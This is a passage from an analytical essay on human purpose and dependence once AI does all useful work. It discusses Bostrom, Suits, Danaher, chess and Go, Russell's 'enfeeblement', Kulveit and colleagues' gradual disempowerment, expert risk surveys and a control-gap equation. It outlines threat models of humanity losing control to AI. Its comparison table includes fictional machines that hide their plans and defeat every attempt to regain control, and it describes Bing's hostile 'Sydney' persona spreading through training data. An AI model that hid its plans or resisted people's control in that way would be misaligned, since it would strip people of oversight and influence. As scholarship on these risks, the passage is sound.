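Suppose a retired teacher wants to speak Italian. Her pension means she does not need to earn money, but she still has to study, because nobody can do it for her. She has a reason to get up on Tuesday for her class, and she will be proud when she can follow an Italian film. In Bostrom's further future, a machine could put the language into her brain overnight. She could still go to the class, but she would no longer need it to learn Italian.

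Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of all practical need for effort "deep redundancy". Bostrom thinks a society could deal with the first by teaching people to enjoy leisure well, through the arts, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. The second is harder because it affects leisure too. Tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and brain editing could replace study. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes the effect on parenthood. If a child would be happier and better off with an AI nanny, parents who insist on raising her themselves are doing it for their own sake.

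Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft body together. These tasks give life its shape, and he asks Greenberg's listeners whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs".

He does not think so. *Deep Utopia* describes what he calls five rings of defence, an image that The Independent also used to present his argument. Each ring is a kind of value that he thinks could survive:

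- **Pleasure.** Technology could make people feel far better than they do now. Bostrom thinks philosophers are too quick to sneer at this, and that it may be the most important item on the list.
- **Experience texture.** People could take pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or the understanding of a difficult truth, which seems better than pleasure with nothing behind it.
- **Autotelic activity.** This means activity worth doing for its own sake, such as dancing.
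- **Artificial purpose.** People could set themselves goals that require their own effort. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees to use only a club to get it there. In the same way, people could adopt goals that exclude the help of AI.
- **Sociocultural entanglement.** Other people, and traditions, can give someone a purpose that a machine cannot take over. A daughter may want her father to speak at her wedding. A robot could write and deliver a better speech, but it would not be her father's.

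Pleasure and texture are the safest of these, because they don't depend on anyone being useful. The wedding speech comes closest to what the displaced workers in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* had lost, since the father really is needed. But this kind of purpose lasts only as long as people keep wanting things from one another. Greenberg has a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but she would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. If AI companions become good enough, fewer people may have something to offer that an AI can't.

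The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life involves producing something of value. By that standard, people in Bostrom's world fall short, because everything they could produce would exist without them. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than people have now. On his own theory of meaning, this can be enough. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning, which anyone deciding whether to enter such a world would need to know.

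Another reviewer, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, similarly objected that the book surveys the possible answers and then ends abruptly, as if its lecturer had run out of time. The blog Bayesian Investor, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), objected instead that the need for purpose may belong to particular cultures. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose. This could strongly support his case if whole populations have lived contentedly without a purpose. But Buddhist monks, for example, live by a strict timetable in a community that depends on them, so they don't show whether people can live contentedly without demands.

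### Nozick's machine

Bostrom's first ring faces an objection from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in a tank with electrodes on her head would believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She could choose her experiences for the next two years and would then forget that she was in the tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. They may also want contact with a reality that nobody has designed for them. If he was right, pleasure cannot be the only thing that matters.

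People may also refuse simply because they don't want to leave the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to suppose that they had been in such a machine all along, and whether they would like to go back to their real lives. Nearly half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. If everyone cared about reality above all else, almost all of them should have left. The experiment weakens Nozick's argument without refuting it, since about half still wanted to leave for a life they knew nothing about.

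Even if Nozick is right, his argument applies to only part of Bostrom's case. The golfers in Bostrom's world really play golf, and the father at the wedding is speaking to his real daughter. Banks's citizens seem to share Nozick's preference for reality, since they scorn the perfect simulation of the concert and compete for seats at the live one. The experience machine is a good argument against a life of artificial bliss, but it doesn't show that people need to be useful, because a person can do real things, and be brave or generous, without anyone depending on her.

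### Suits and the playing of games

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits offers the fullest defence of artificial purpose in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and dies when winter comes. Suits makes him a philosopher who dies for his principles and whose disciples question him about them.

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or crossing a line. Its rules forbid the easiest way of reaching the goal. The players accept the rules because the game would not exist without them. A sprinter could reach the finishing line sooner by cutting across the field, but then she would not be running a race.

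Suits then describes a Utopia in which machines do all the work and people have solved every other problem, including emotional and moral ones. Some people there might still want to build houses or pursue scientific truth. But the houses are already available and the truths already known, so these people would be choosing a slow way to get something they could have at once, and would therefore be playing games. Suits concludes that game playing makes Utopia possible, because without it people there would have nothing to do. In a passage that Heath (2017) quotes in *Why the Culture Wins*, Suits writes that Utopia's great institutions would be those "which foster sport and other games".

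Suits's definition of a game is valuable because it explains how effort can be worthwhile when its result is not, as with Bostrom's golfer. His argument about Utopia is weaker. Even if games were the only activity left once people had solved their problems, this would not make games the best kind of life. A prisoner with only a pack of cards is not living an ideal life by playing solitaire. Other activities might also remain, such as talking with a friend or listening to a concert, which don't involve trying to overcome an obstacle.

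Suits was uneasy himself, and at the end of the book his Grasshopper worries that most people would not want to spend their lives playing games, because they need to believe that what they do is useful. If so, Utopia would have to hide the truth from them.

Joseph Heath, a philosopher who admires Banks, thinks the Culture has this problem. He argues that hobbies cannot give meaning to a life because they are optional. People could stop and "it would make no difference". He thinks the citizens escape this problem only through Contact's missions, which amount to a religion whose creed is the spread of the Culture. He compares the Culture with the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek* who absorb every society they meet, except that Banks gets the reader to side with the Culture.

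Something optional can still make a difference, however. Nobody has to marry, have children or join a choir, but if a choir's only bass leaves, the other singers will miss him and the concert may not happen. Heath's objection is stronger when someone plays alone, or when a machine can sing bass and the other singers don't mind. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, makes a similar complaint. He fights for the Idirans because he finds the Culture frivolous, and Heath argues that he is really missing depth. But the Idirans get their depth from a holy war, which is a poor argument for their way of life.

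### Danaher's two utopias

The Irish philosopher John Danaher applies these ideas to the near future in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks machines will make people obsolete in more and more activities, and that society should welcome this in paid work, because he considers most work bad for people. But he fears that outside work, automation will break the link between what people do and good outcomes in the world, distract them, put them under the influence of systems they can't understand, and weaken their autonomy and their sense of themselves as agents.

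Danaher considers two solutions. In a "Cyborg Utopia", people would merge with technology to keep up with the machines. He finds this tempting but suspects that it would prolong the competition for work and leave people reliant on whoever makes the implants. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", where people stop competing and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes activities. A chess club would count, so "virtual" doesn't have to mean computer simulation. He rejects the comparison with Nozick's experience machine because players make real choices, develop real skills and form real friendships.

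Danaher's argument explains well how people might live in a safe society. A good amateur cellist has a skill, a community and a standard to aim at, though nobody needs her to play. The argument is weaker on the problem of control, which he lists among his own fears. If everyone retires to play games, somebody or something else decides who gets the cellos and the concert halls. Banks dealt with this by inventing kind Minds. Danaher is writing about the actual world, where he has only ordinary politics to rely on, and governments would need his players as little as they would need Harari's "useless class".

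### What happened to chess and Go

Chess and Go players have already experienced a small version of deep redundancy. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in a six-game match. A chess program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Go followed in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one. Human thought about either game is now pointless for anyone who only wants to find the best move.

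Chess has flourished anyway. The website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members. The figure counts registered accounts, many of which must be idle or duplicates, and the game owed much of its growth to the pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* (2020). Even so, the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon an activity once machines do it better. Matches between programs, which play much better chess than the human champions, attract few spectators.

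Go is a less encouraging example, because nothing like the chess boom followed AlphaGo. Surveys of leisure in Japan have recorded a long decline in the number of Go players, but it began decades before AlphaGo, so computers cannot have started it.

Human skill at Go seems to have improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to estimate how much each of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 changed the player's chance of winning. The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

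Go programs can fairly be used to rate players who trained with them. Such players would naturally come to play more like the programs, but the programs really do win, so playing more like them is a fair sign of improvement. It is harder to tell how much the players understand and how much they remember. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who also studied professional Go, found the most improvement in the early part of the game, where the program's recommended moves are easiest to memorise. Even so, the Go players improved after training with AI, while the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell after they began using it.

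The rules probably explain the difference. A Go professional can prepare with a program but has to play without it, against an opponent who has prepared in the same way, so he has good reason to turn the machine's advice into knowledge of his own. The Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT had less reason to do so, because they could simply ask for the answer during practice. Tournament players have adopted Bostrom's artificial purpose by agreeing on a goal that excludes the machine. They also have to enforce the exclusion, since a player with a hidden phone can beat a grandmaster. Gurgeh cheated in a similar way, with the help of a drone.

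Some players did lose their purpose. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best, and being the best human was no longer the same thing. Most chess players hardly seem to mind that computers can beat them, perhaps because they were never the best in the world. An amateur who already knew that Kasparov could beat her lost little when a computer beat him.

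Chess and Go are therefore good evidence that people will keep practising a difficult skill for its own sake, but weaker evidence that they will keep practising a skill because someone needs the result. Chess had no practical use for computers to take over. Machines also replaced the people whom offices employed to do long calculations by hand, and payroll calculation did not become a popular competition. Someone whose pride came from being useful to a patient or a customer would get little comfort from the popularity of chess.

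The players also live in a society that still needs them for other things. A nurse who plays chess online in the evening has a job, a wage and colleagues, so her hobby only has to provide part of her life's meaning. Bostrom, Suits and Danaher ask whether such activities could provide nearly all of it, for nearly everyone, for a lifetime. Professional players come closer to this, since they devote most of their lives to the game. But they also earn a living from it, and they are a few thousand unusually good players who chose it.

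## How the fear became a named AI risk

Bostrom and Danaher ask what people would live for once machines did everything well and everyone shared the benefits. Other writers doubt that people would reach that point. Since 2000 they have added the old fear of dependence on machines to researchers' lists of AI risks and changed its explanation. Forster's people lose control because they like being comfortable, whereas in the newest accounts people lose it because they have to compete.

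### The Unabomber's argument

Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* how a conversation in a hotel bar had alarmed him. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had given him part of a forthcoming book in which people became almost immortal by merging with robots. Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Readers learnt his name only on the next page.

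Kaczynski imagines computers that do everything better than people. He writes that humanity "might easily permit itself to drift" into dependence on them, and does not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Meanwhile, society grows so complicated that nobody can make the decisions that keep it running. By then people cannot switch the machines off, because doing so would amount to suicide.

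He also considered what would happen if people kept control. A small elite would run the large systems and have no use for anyone else's work. It might kill everyone else, or quietly lower their birth rate until they died out. A kinder elite would feed everyone, find each person a wholesome hobby and offer "treatment" to anyone still dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals, roughly as Butler had predicted for humanity in 1863.

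Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Even so, Joy saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt he had to confront it.

Kaczynski's reasoning has a gap, because people can depend on a machine without obeying it. Switching off the electricity grid would kill many people, but people still decide what the grid does. He fills the gap by supposing that the necessary decisions will become too hard for people to make, and he gives no evidence for this in the passage. His account of the elite doesn't need this assumption, only machines that make most people's work unnecessary.

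Joy found related ideas in a book by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though he thought governments might prevent this for a long while by taxing the robots' output. Joy also asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with this, but people can also get used to things getting worse, as Forster's characters did with mouldy fruit.

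Joy's essay was mainly about his fear that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would copy themselves out of control, not about dependence. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted that it was other people who pounced on the Kaczynski quotation.

### Russell and the cruise ship

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) named the fear "enfeeblement" and described its mechanism more exactly. Children are born without the knowledge needed to run a civilisation, and books can store that knowledge but not use it, so every generation has had to learn it again. Russell estimates that about a hundred billion people have lived, and that together they have spent around a trillion years teaching and learning. If machines can use the knowledge as well as store it, people no longer have a practical reason to learn it.

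On Russell's account, a society can lose a skill even if nobody who has it forgets it. Suppose 4,000 people practise a trade, with ages spread evenly between 25 and 65, and apprentices stop coming. After twenty years 2,000 are left, all over 45, and after forty years there are none, although each of them was good at the job until they retired. Studies of experienced doctors who get out of practice therefore bear only indirectly on his argument. Whether beginners still learn matters more, and the Turkish school experiment gives more reason for concern about that.

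Russell fears that people will become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", an image he takes from the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008). In the film, people have left a rubbish-covered Earth on what they thought would be a five-year cruise. Seven hundred years later their descendants are still aboard the starship Axiom, too fat to walk easily. They ride motorised chairs and talk through screens, even to someone in the next chair. An autopilot runs the ship, and the captain has little to do except make the morning announcements.

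Comfort explains why the passengers never ask to go home, but they couldn't return anyway, because the autopilot is following a secret order never to go back to Earth. The head of the company behind the cruise gave that order centuries earlier, when he decided that nobody could clean up the planet. As in Forster's story, somebody in power made a decision that later generations know nothing about.

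The film is also more hopeful than Russell. The captain becomes curious about a scrap of soil and spends an evening asking the ship's computer about Earth, farming and dancing. Later he struggles to his feet and switches off the autopilot, and during the closing credits the passengers learn to grow food with the robots' help.

This suggests an objection to Russell. A machine that can do a job can probably teach it, so knowledge might survive a generation that did not learn it. That would be some protection, as long as the machines still worked and people wanted to learn before they had to. The captain learns because he is curious, but an easy life gives few people a reason to wonder how things like sewers work.

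Russell thinks the remedy has to be cultural as well as technical. He wants a culture that values "autonomy, agency, and ability" (quoted in Rousse, 2026, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*). Such a culture could keep people playing chess and the cello, but it seems less likely to keep enough of them learning to maintain a chemical plant, because few people do that for pleasure.

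### Why institutions look after people

Russell's argument is mainly about what people know. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve ordinary people as well as they do, and what would happen if the reason went away. Part of the reason is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

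Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. A woman in a rich country can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI takes over nearly all work, as Harari also fears, workers will no longer receive that money, and businesses will make what its new holders want.

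Human skills could begin to decline before AI is good enough to replace them. Firms and students have little reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over, so they invest in AI instead, which helps it take over sooner. This offers an economic explanation for the missing apprentices Russell describes.

Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped to bring about public schools and the vote. Even a dictator relies on police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that raised its money from AI companies and kept order with machines would not have to worry about such a refusal.

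Kulveit and colleagues borrow from biology in their argument about culture, treating beliefs, songs and customs as things that spread from person to person. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems also create culture and pass it on, that limit weakens. Their early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its conversations and journalists wrote about them, the text ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' chatbots could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern can persist in machines, but it spread mostly because people were fascinated by it, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

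Governments can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both lawmakers and popular culture. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can likewise lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, while the workers have less money to oppose it.

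### Richer and less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence. Suppose an economy now produces 100 units, of which people command 80. Many years later it produces 1,000 units, of which they command 100. They are a quarter richer, but their share has fallen from 80% to 10%, and most of what the economy does has nothing to do with them. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

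In absolute disempowerment, people cannot get what they need. AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, much as Moravec had predicted, or the supply chains they rely on shut down because serving people is no longer profitable. Entertainment could still be cheap, so a family might have all the virtual worlds it wanted but be unable to afford a house. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at this stage to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

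*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate category and maps it in a flowchart, in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The chart leaves out people who are prosperous but no longer matter. They are closer to what Forster was worried about, but they are hard to fit into a risk model because no single event marks their loss. Whether their fate is a catastrophe depends on how much people value having a say when they are comfortable without one, and Asimov's Susan Calvin would not have objected to it.

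### From comfort to competition

Suppose two haulage firms use AI to plan their routes, and one has a dispatcher check every plan. Her checks catch an occasional mistake, but they cost money and take an hour each morning. If customers prefer the cheaper and faster firm, the careful one has to drop the checks or close. This can happen even if nobody has become lazy and the dispatcher would gladly have gone on checking.

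Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control because organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that do not, and countries are under the same pressure from their rivals. They quote the political scientist MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Someone who has grown too comfortable can change that alone, as the captain in *WALL-E* does. The careful haulage firm can't solve its problem alone, because it needs its rivals to check their plans too, and that takes a law or an agreement. Countries have no government above them to pass such a law. A country that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence might find that the strongest economies were those whose citizens had the least influence.

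Competition does not always put careful firms at a disadvantage. Airlines compete fiercely and still carry pilots, because regulators require them and most passengers would probably refuse to fly without them. If the dispatcher's checks prevented expensive crashes, the careful firm might outcompete its rivals. The argument is strongest where mistakes are rare or harm someone other than the customer.

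Comfort also remains one of the causes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get unlimited patience and affection from others, and AI companions can supply both. People can turn to these companions without any pressure from competitors.

Firms are adopting AI quickly. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026, according to census figures in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). But these figures do not distinguish companies that use AI for tasks such as drafting letters from those that have handed decisions over to it.

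### Objections and replies

People who lost their wages could still own shares in the companies that run AI. If everyone did, the profits would reach them and businesses would go on making what people wanted. Most people own very little, however, and shares are worth something only while a government enforces the owner's claim. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who observes that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But hardly any of those landowners went hungry, so the example illustrates only relative disempowerment, not absolute disempowerment.

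Voters could tax the AI companies and share out the money. This might work, since pensioners in many countries keep a great deal of political influence after employers have stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments now depend on their citizens' taxes, whereas citizens living on such payments would depend on the government and find it harder to oppose. Pensioners' influence may also depend partly on living among younger people who are still needed as workers and police.

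The best evidence on this point comes from "rentier states", countries whose governments live largely on oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as proof that a government becomes less responsive to its people when it does not depend on them, but the research is divided. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with authoritarian rule. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause it. Norway was a democracy when it found its oil in 1969 and still is. Perhaps good institutions can survive the loss of their original support if they are in place first, though Norway's government has always needed its people.

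Courts and laws already protect people whom no employer needs, such as the very old and the severely disabled. But human judges and officials apply those laws, and they can picture themselves or their parents in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to draft and interpret more of the law, until people cannot follow it without AI's help. A legislature could require that a person decide every case, but it would have to keep that rule while a neighbouring country saved money by dropping it.

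AI might also work on people's behalf. A tenant without time to read a 300-page planning proposal could have her own AI read it and object for her. Kulveit and colleagues list such "AI delegates" among their remedies, and the idea has an advantage over the others because it helps people keep up with machines instead of holding the machines back. But a delegate that stops to consult its owner is slower than one that doesn't, so the haulage firm's problem remains, though it is smaller. The tenant also has to notice when her delegate has misunderstood her.

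In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the idea of a smooth decline. He complains that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and act on their interpretation. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, expecting AI to take over could set off strikes, political movements or conflict between countries long before any takeover. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks it could matter more than the technology people were expecting.

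Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the public, and that governments with AI surveillance could predict unrest and stop it early. Resistance might fail for these reasons, but they give no evidence that it would. Jedlička makes a smooth decline look unlikely, but he does not show that the opposition would win. Conflict could even speed up the decline. In his own example from the history of weapons, the success of the atomic bomb project helped to persuade governments to spend much more on military science.

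### How 272 specialists rated it

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into 24 kinds, groups the loss of control, purpose and ability under one entry, "loss of human agency and autonomy". The entry covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems reducing human control, which may leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled".

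Saeri and colleagues used these 24 kinds of risk in their survey of 272 specialists, run between September and November 2025. Of these, 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency, more than for most other risks. The specialists did not rank it among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Assuming practical precautions were in place, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but only five risks more than 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so their estimate for it lies between 5% and 10%.

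This is a high number for a catastrophe within five years, but the survey measured this fear poorly. Participants rated severity on a scale covering ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The scale did not include lost skill or lost purpose. Specialists who expected people to become helpless and aimless could report that only as harm in one of the ten areas, and only if they expected it by 2030, whereas Russell's argument is about generations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that gradual social change may be harder to fit to their scale than an attack.

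The scale may also explain why over-reliance on AI, a separate entry in the database, ranked eighth when participants chose the risks that concerned them most but twentieth for severity. People may dislike the prospect of dependence without expecting it to kill a million people or cost $100 billion.

Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe falls under other headings in the survey. The specialists put the chance of catastrophe without new precautions at 18% from the concentration of power and about 17% from competition between developers. They seem to worry less that people will grow helpless than that a few owners will control the machines, which is closer to Kaczynski's warning about an elite than to his warning about drift. The researcher Andrew Critch is far more pessimistic about the drift. He wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying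 out as a result, most likely starting in the 2030s. This is one person's judgement, and the claim is much stronger than anything the survey asked about.

Large companies rarely mention the subject. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies in early 2026 and found that five risks made up over half of all the risks acknowledged: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluing of human creativity. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. One explanation is that companies write about what might bring them a lawsuit or bad publicity. A customer can sue over a discriminatory decision but would find it hard to sue over having come to rely too much on a useful product.

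### A way back

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish dependence from permanent disempowerment more carefully than most earlier writers. In their account, people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic means of regaining it. Only the last step makes disempowerment permanent, and it could happen while people were alive, healthy and rich. A society that has delegated a great deal may still have the right to overrule its machines, other systems it could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

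They insist that each step needs its own evidence. The arguments in this section only partly meet this standard. People are clearly delegating decisions to AI. There are some signs, for example in conversations with Claude, that a few of them lose influence over their own choices, but much less evidence that whole societies do. The claim that this loss could become irreversible is supported only by argument.

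Sienicki and Sienicki also write the problem of control as an equation:

*G(t)* = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences, *C*<sub>control</sub> is the ability of people and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them, and *G* is the gap. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than people's means of control. There are no agreed units for either quantity, so the equation is shorthand and cannot be used to set a warning level. A widening gap may be safe if the controls began with plenty to spare, and a steady one may already be dangerous. The equation also leaves out recovery, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat separately and which may matter more for a slow loss. A town that cannot stop its water company's AI from making a bad decision is in much less trouble if it still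 has engineers who can run the pumps.

### Whether people would still care

Rousse, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that Russell identified the right danger but misjudged what was most at stake. People might lose knowledge and control and still have lives full of things that matter to them. Rousse fears that they will lose the capacity to care. To care, in his sense, is to find that some things matter more than others and to be drawn into doing something about them. This need not involve affection or be especially good, since members of a drug cartel care about their business.

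Rousse describes this capacity as a set of four skills that people have to practise:

- Receptivity is being open to things nobody planned, as when a person falls in love. An app that arranges every option in advance leaves less room for it.
- Articulation is turning a vague unease into words that other people can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" did this for women who had suffered it at work.
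- Commitment under uncertainty is taking on a person or project with no guarantee that it will turn out well.
- Coordination is making requests and promises, and putting things right when someone breaks a promise.

An AI system that always recommends the best option, drafts every message and manages every appointment takes away people's chances to practise these skills. Rousse therefore wants designers to stop "catering" to users (supplying whatever they ask for) and to build systems that help them work out and pursue what they care about.

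His account explains how a loss of skill could become a loss of purpose, a link usually taken for granted. It also fits the experience of Claude users who had romantic messages written for them and then felt that the words were not theirs. But Rousse offers no measurements, and it is not obvious that caring fades through lack of practice as mental arithmetic might. The unemployed men of Marienthal stopped making plans because of poverty and lost work, not because their lives had become too convenient. Convenience can also leave people more time for what they care about, as it did for the chatbot user who took longer lunches with her colleagues.

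Rousse's remedy raises the problem of paternalism again. He agrees with the writer Brian Christian that a good carer often acts against what a person wants in the moment for her own good. Parents do this with children, who can refuse once they grow up. An adult whose AI held back an answer so that she could practise finding her own words would want to be able to switch that feature off, and if most people did so, the design would protect few people.

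## The cases compared, and the sceptics' objections

The writers in the earlier sections disagree about what people could lose and why. The table lists the nine main cases by date.

| Case | What people lose | Cause | Do they consent? | Can they turn back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster (1909) | Strength, first-hand knowledge and control, then in many cases their lives | Comfort, divided knowledge, and rulers who kill the strong | Mostly, but only after the authorities crushed a rebellion | No, though some people may survive outside |
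| Williamson (1947) | Nearly all choice | Robots that put safety above obedience | Only at first, when the robots offer free help | No |
| Asimov (1950) | A say in humanity's future | Machines that plan better and hide their plans | Nobody asks them | No, because the Machines defeat every attempt |
| Vonnegut (1952) | Purpose and respect | Factories that need few workers | Mostly not | They revolt, fail and start mending the machines |
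| Toffler (1970) | The ability to decide sensibly | Change that outruns people's ability to adapt | To each new product, but not to the overall pace | Probably, if the pace slows |
| Banks (from 1987) | Perhaps the feeling of being needed | Kind Minds that do all the important work | Yes, though the Minds have shaped them | Individuals can leave, but the whole society probably can't do without the Minds |
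| Russell (2019) | The knowledge needed to run a civilisation | No practical reason to learn it | Yes, by neglect | With more difficulty in each generation |
| Bostrom (2024) | Any practical need for effort | AI that does everything better | He assumes that the change went well | He is asking how people could live well there |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Competition between firms and between countries | Often not, because careful firms lose business | With more and more difficulty, and eventually perhaps not at all |

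Nearly all of the nine cases involve a loss of control. Bostrom's does not, because he assumes that people have already solved that problem. Lost ability is central only to Forster and Russell, since Toffler's harried people would probably recover in a quiet year. The experiments on doctors, schoolchildren and programmers therefore bear directly on only two of the cases. A sceptic who proved that people never lose a skill would answer Russell but not Asimov or Vonnegut.

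The writers also contradict one another. Forster attributes people's suffering to a lack of change around them, while Toffler attributes it to constant change. Forster's Vashti is content, while Vonnegut's displaced workers in Ilium are ashamed and bored. Anyone who believes all nine writers can treat both contentment and misery as signs of harm, and then no survey of people's feelings could prove them wrong. Each case therefore has to be tested separately.

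Two of the disagreements affect what people should do. Russell's remedy is a culture that values ability, but a country that adopted it would be at a disadvantage in the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Banks's Minds are kind to people they don't need, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would be.

The nine cases aren't independent either, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Forster was answering Wells, Williamson seems to have been answering Asimov, Vonnegut took his economics from Wiener, and Russell took his best-known image from a Pixar film.

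### Evidence from things that never happened

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, objected to using stories as evidence at all. He wanted people to take advanced AI seriously, and was tired of hearing about *The Terminator* whenever he raised the subject.

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that a storyteller has to entertain. He quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out and nothing replaced it. That may be much more likely than a heroic victory over an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. His second complaint is that an author cannot leave the details of a story uncertain. In his parody, a hero boarding an alien ship carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. An author has to choose one weapon, and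 every such choice is another chance to be wrong about the future.

The collapse in Forster's story requires at least six things. People stop going anywhere, they come to despise first-hand knowledge, nobody understands the whole Machine, they begin to worship it, they get used to its faults, and no other system can take over. If each had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 12%. Readers tend to find a story more convincing as the details build up, although each detail makes that exact story less likely. A society could reach the same end by another route, so a low figure for Forster's sequence doesn't make that end equally unlikely.

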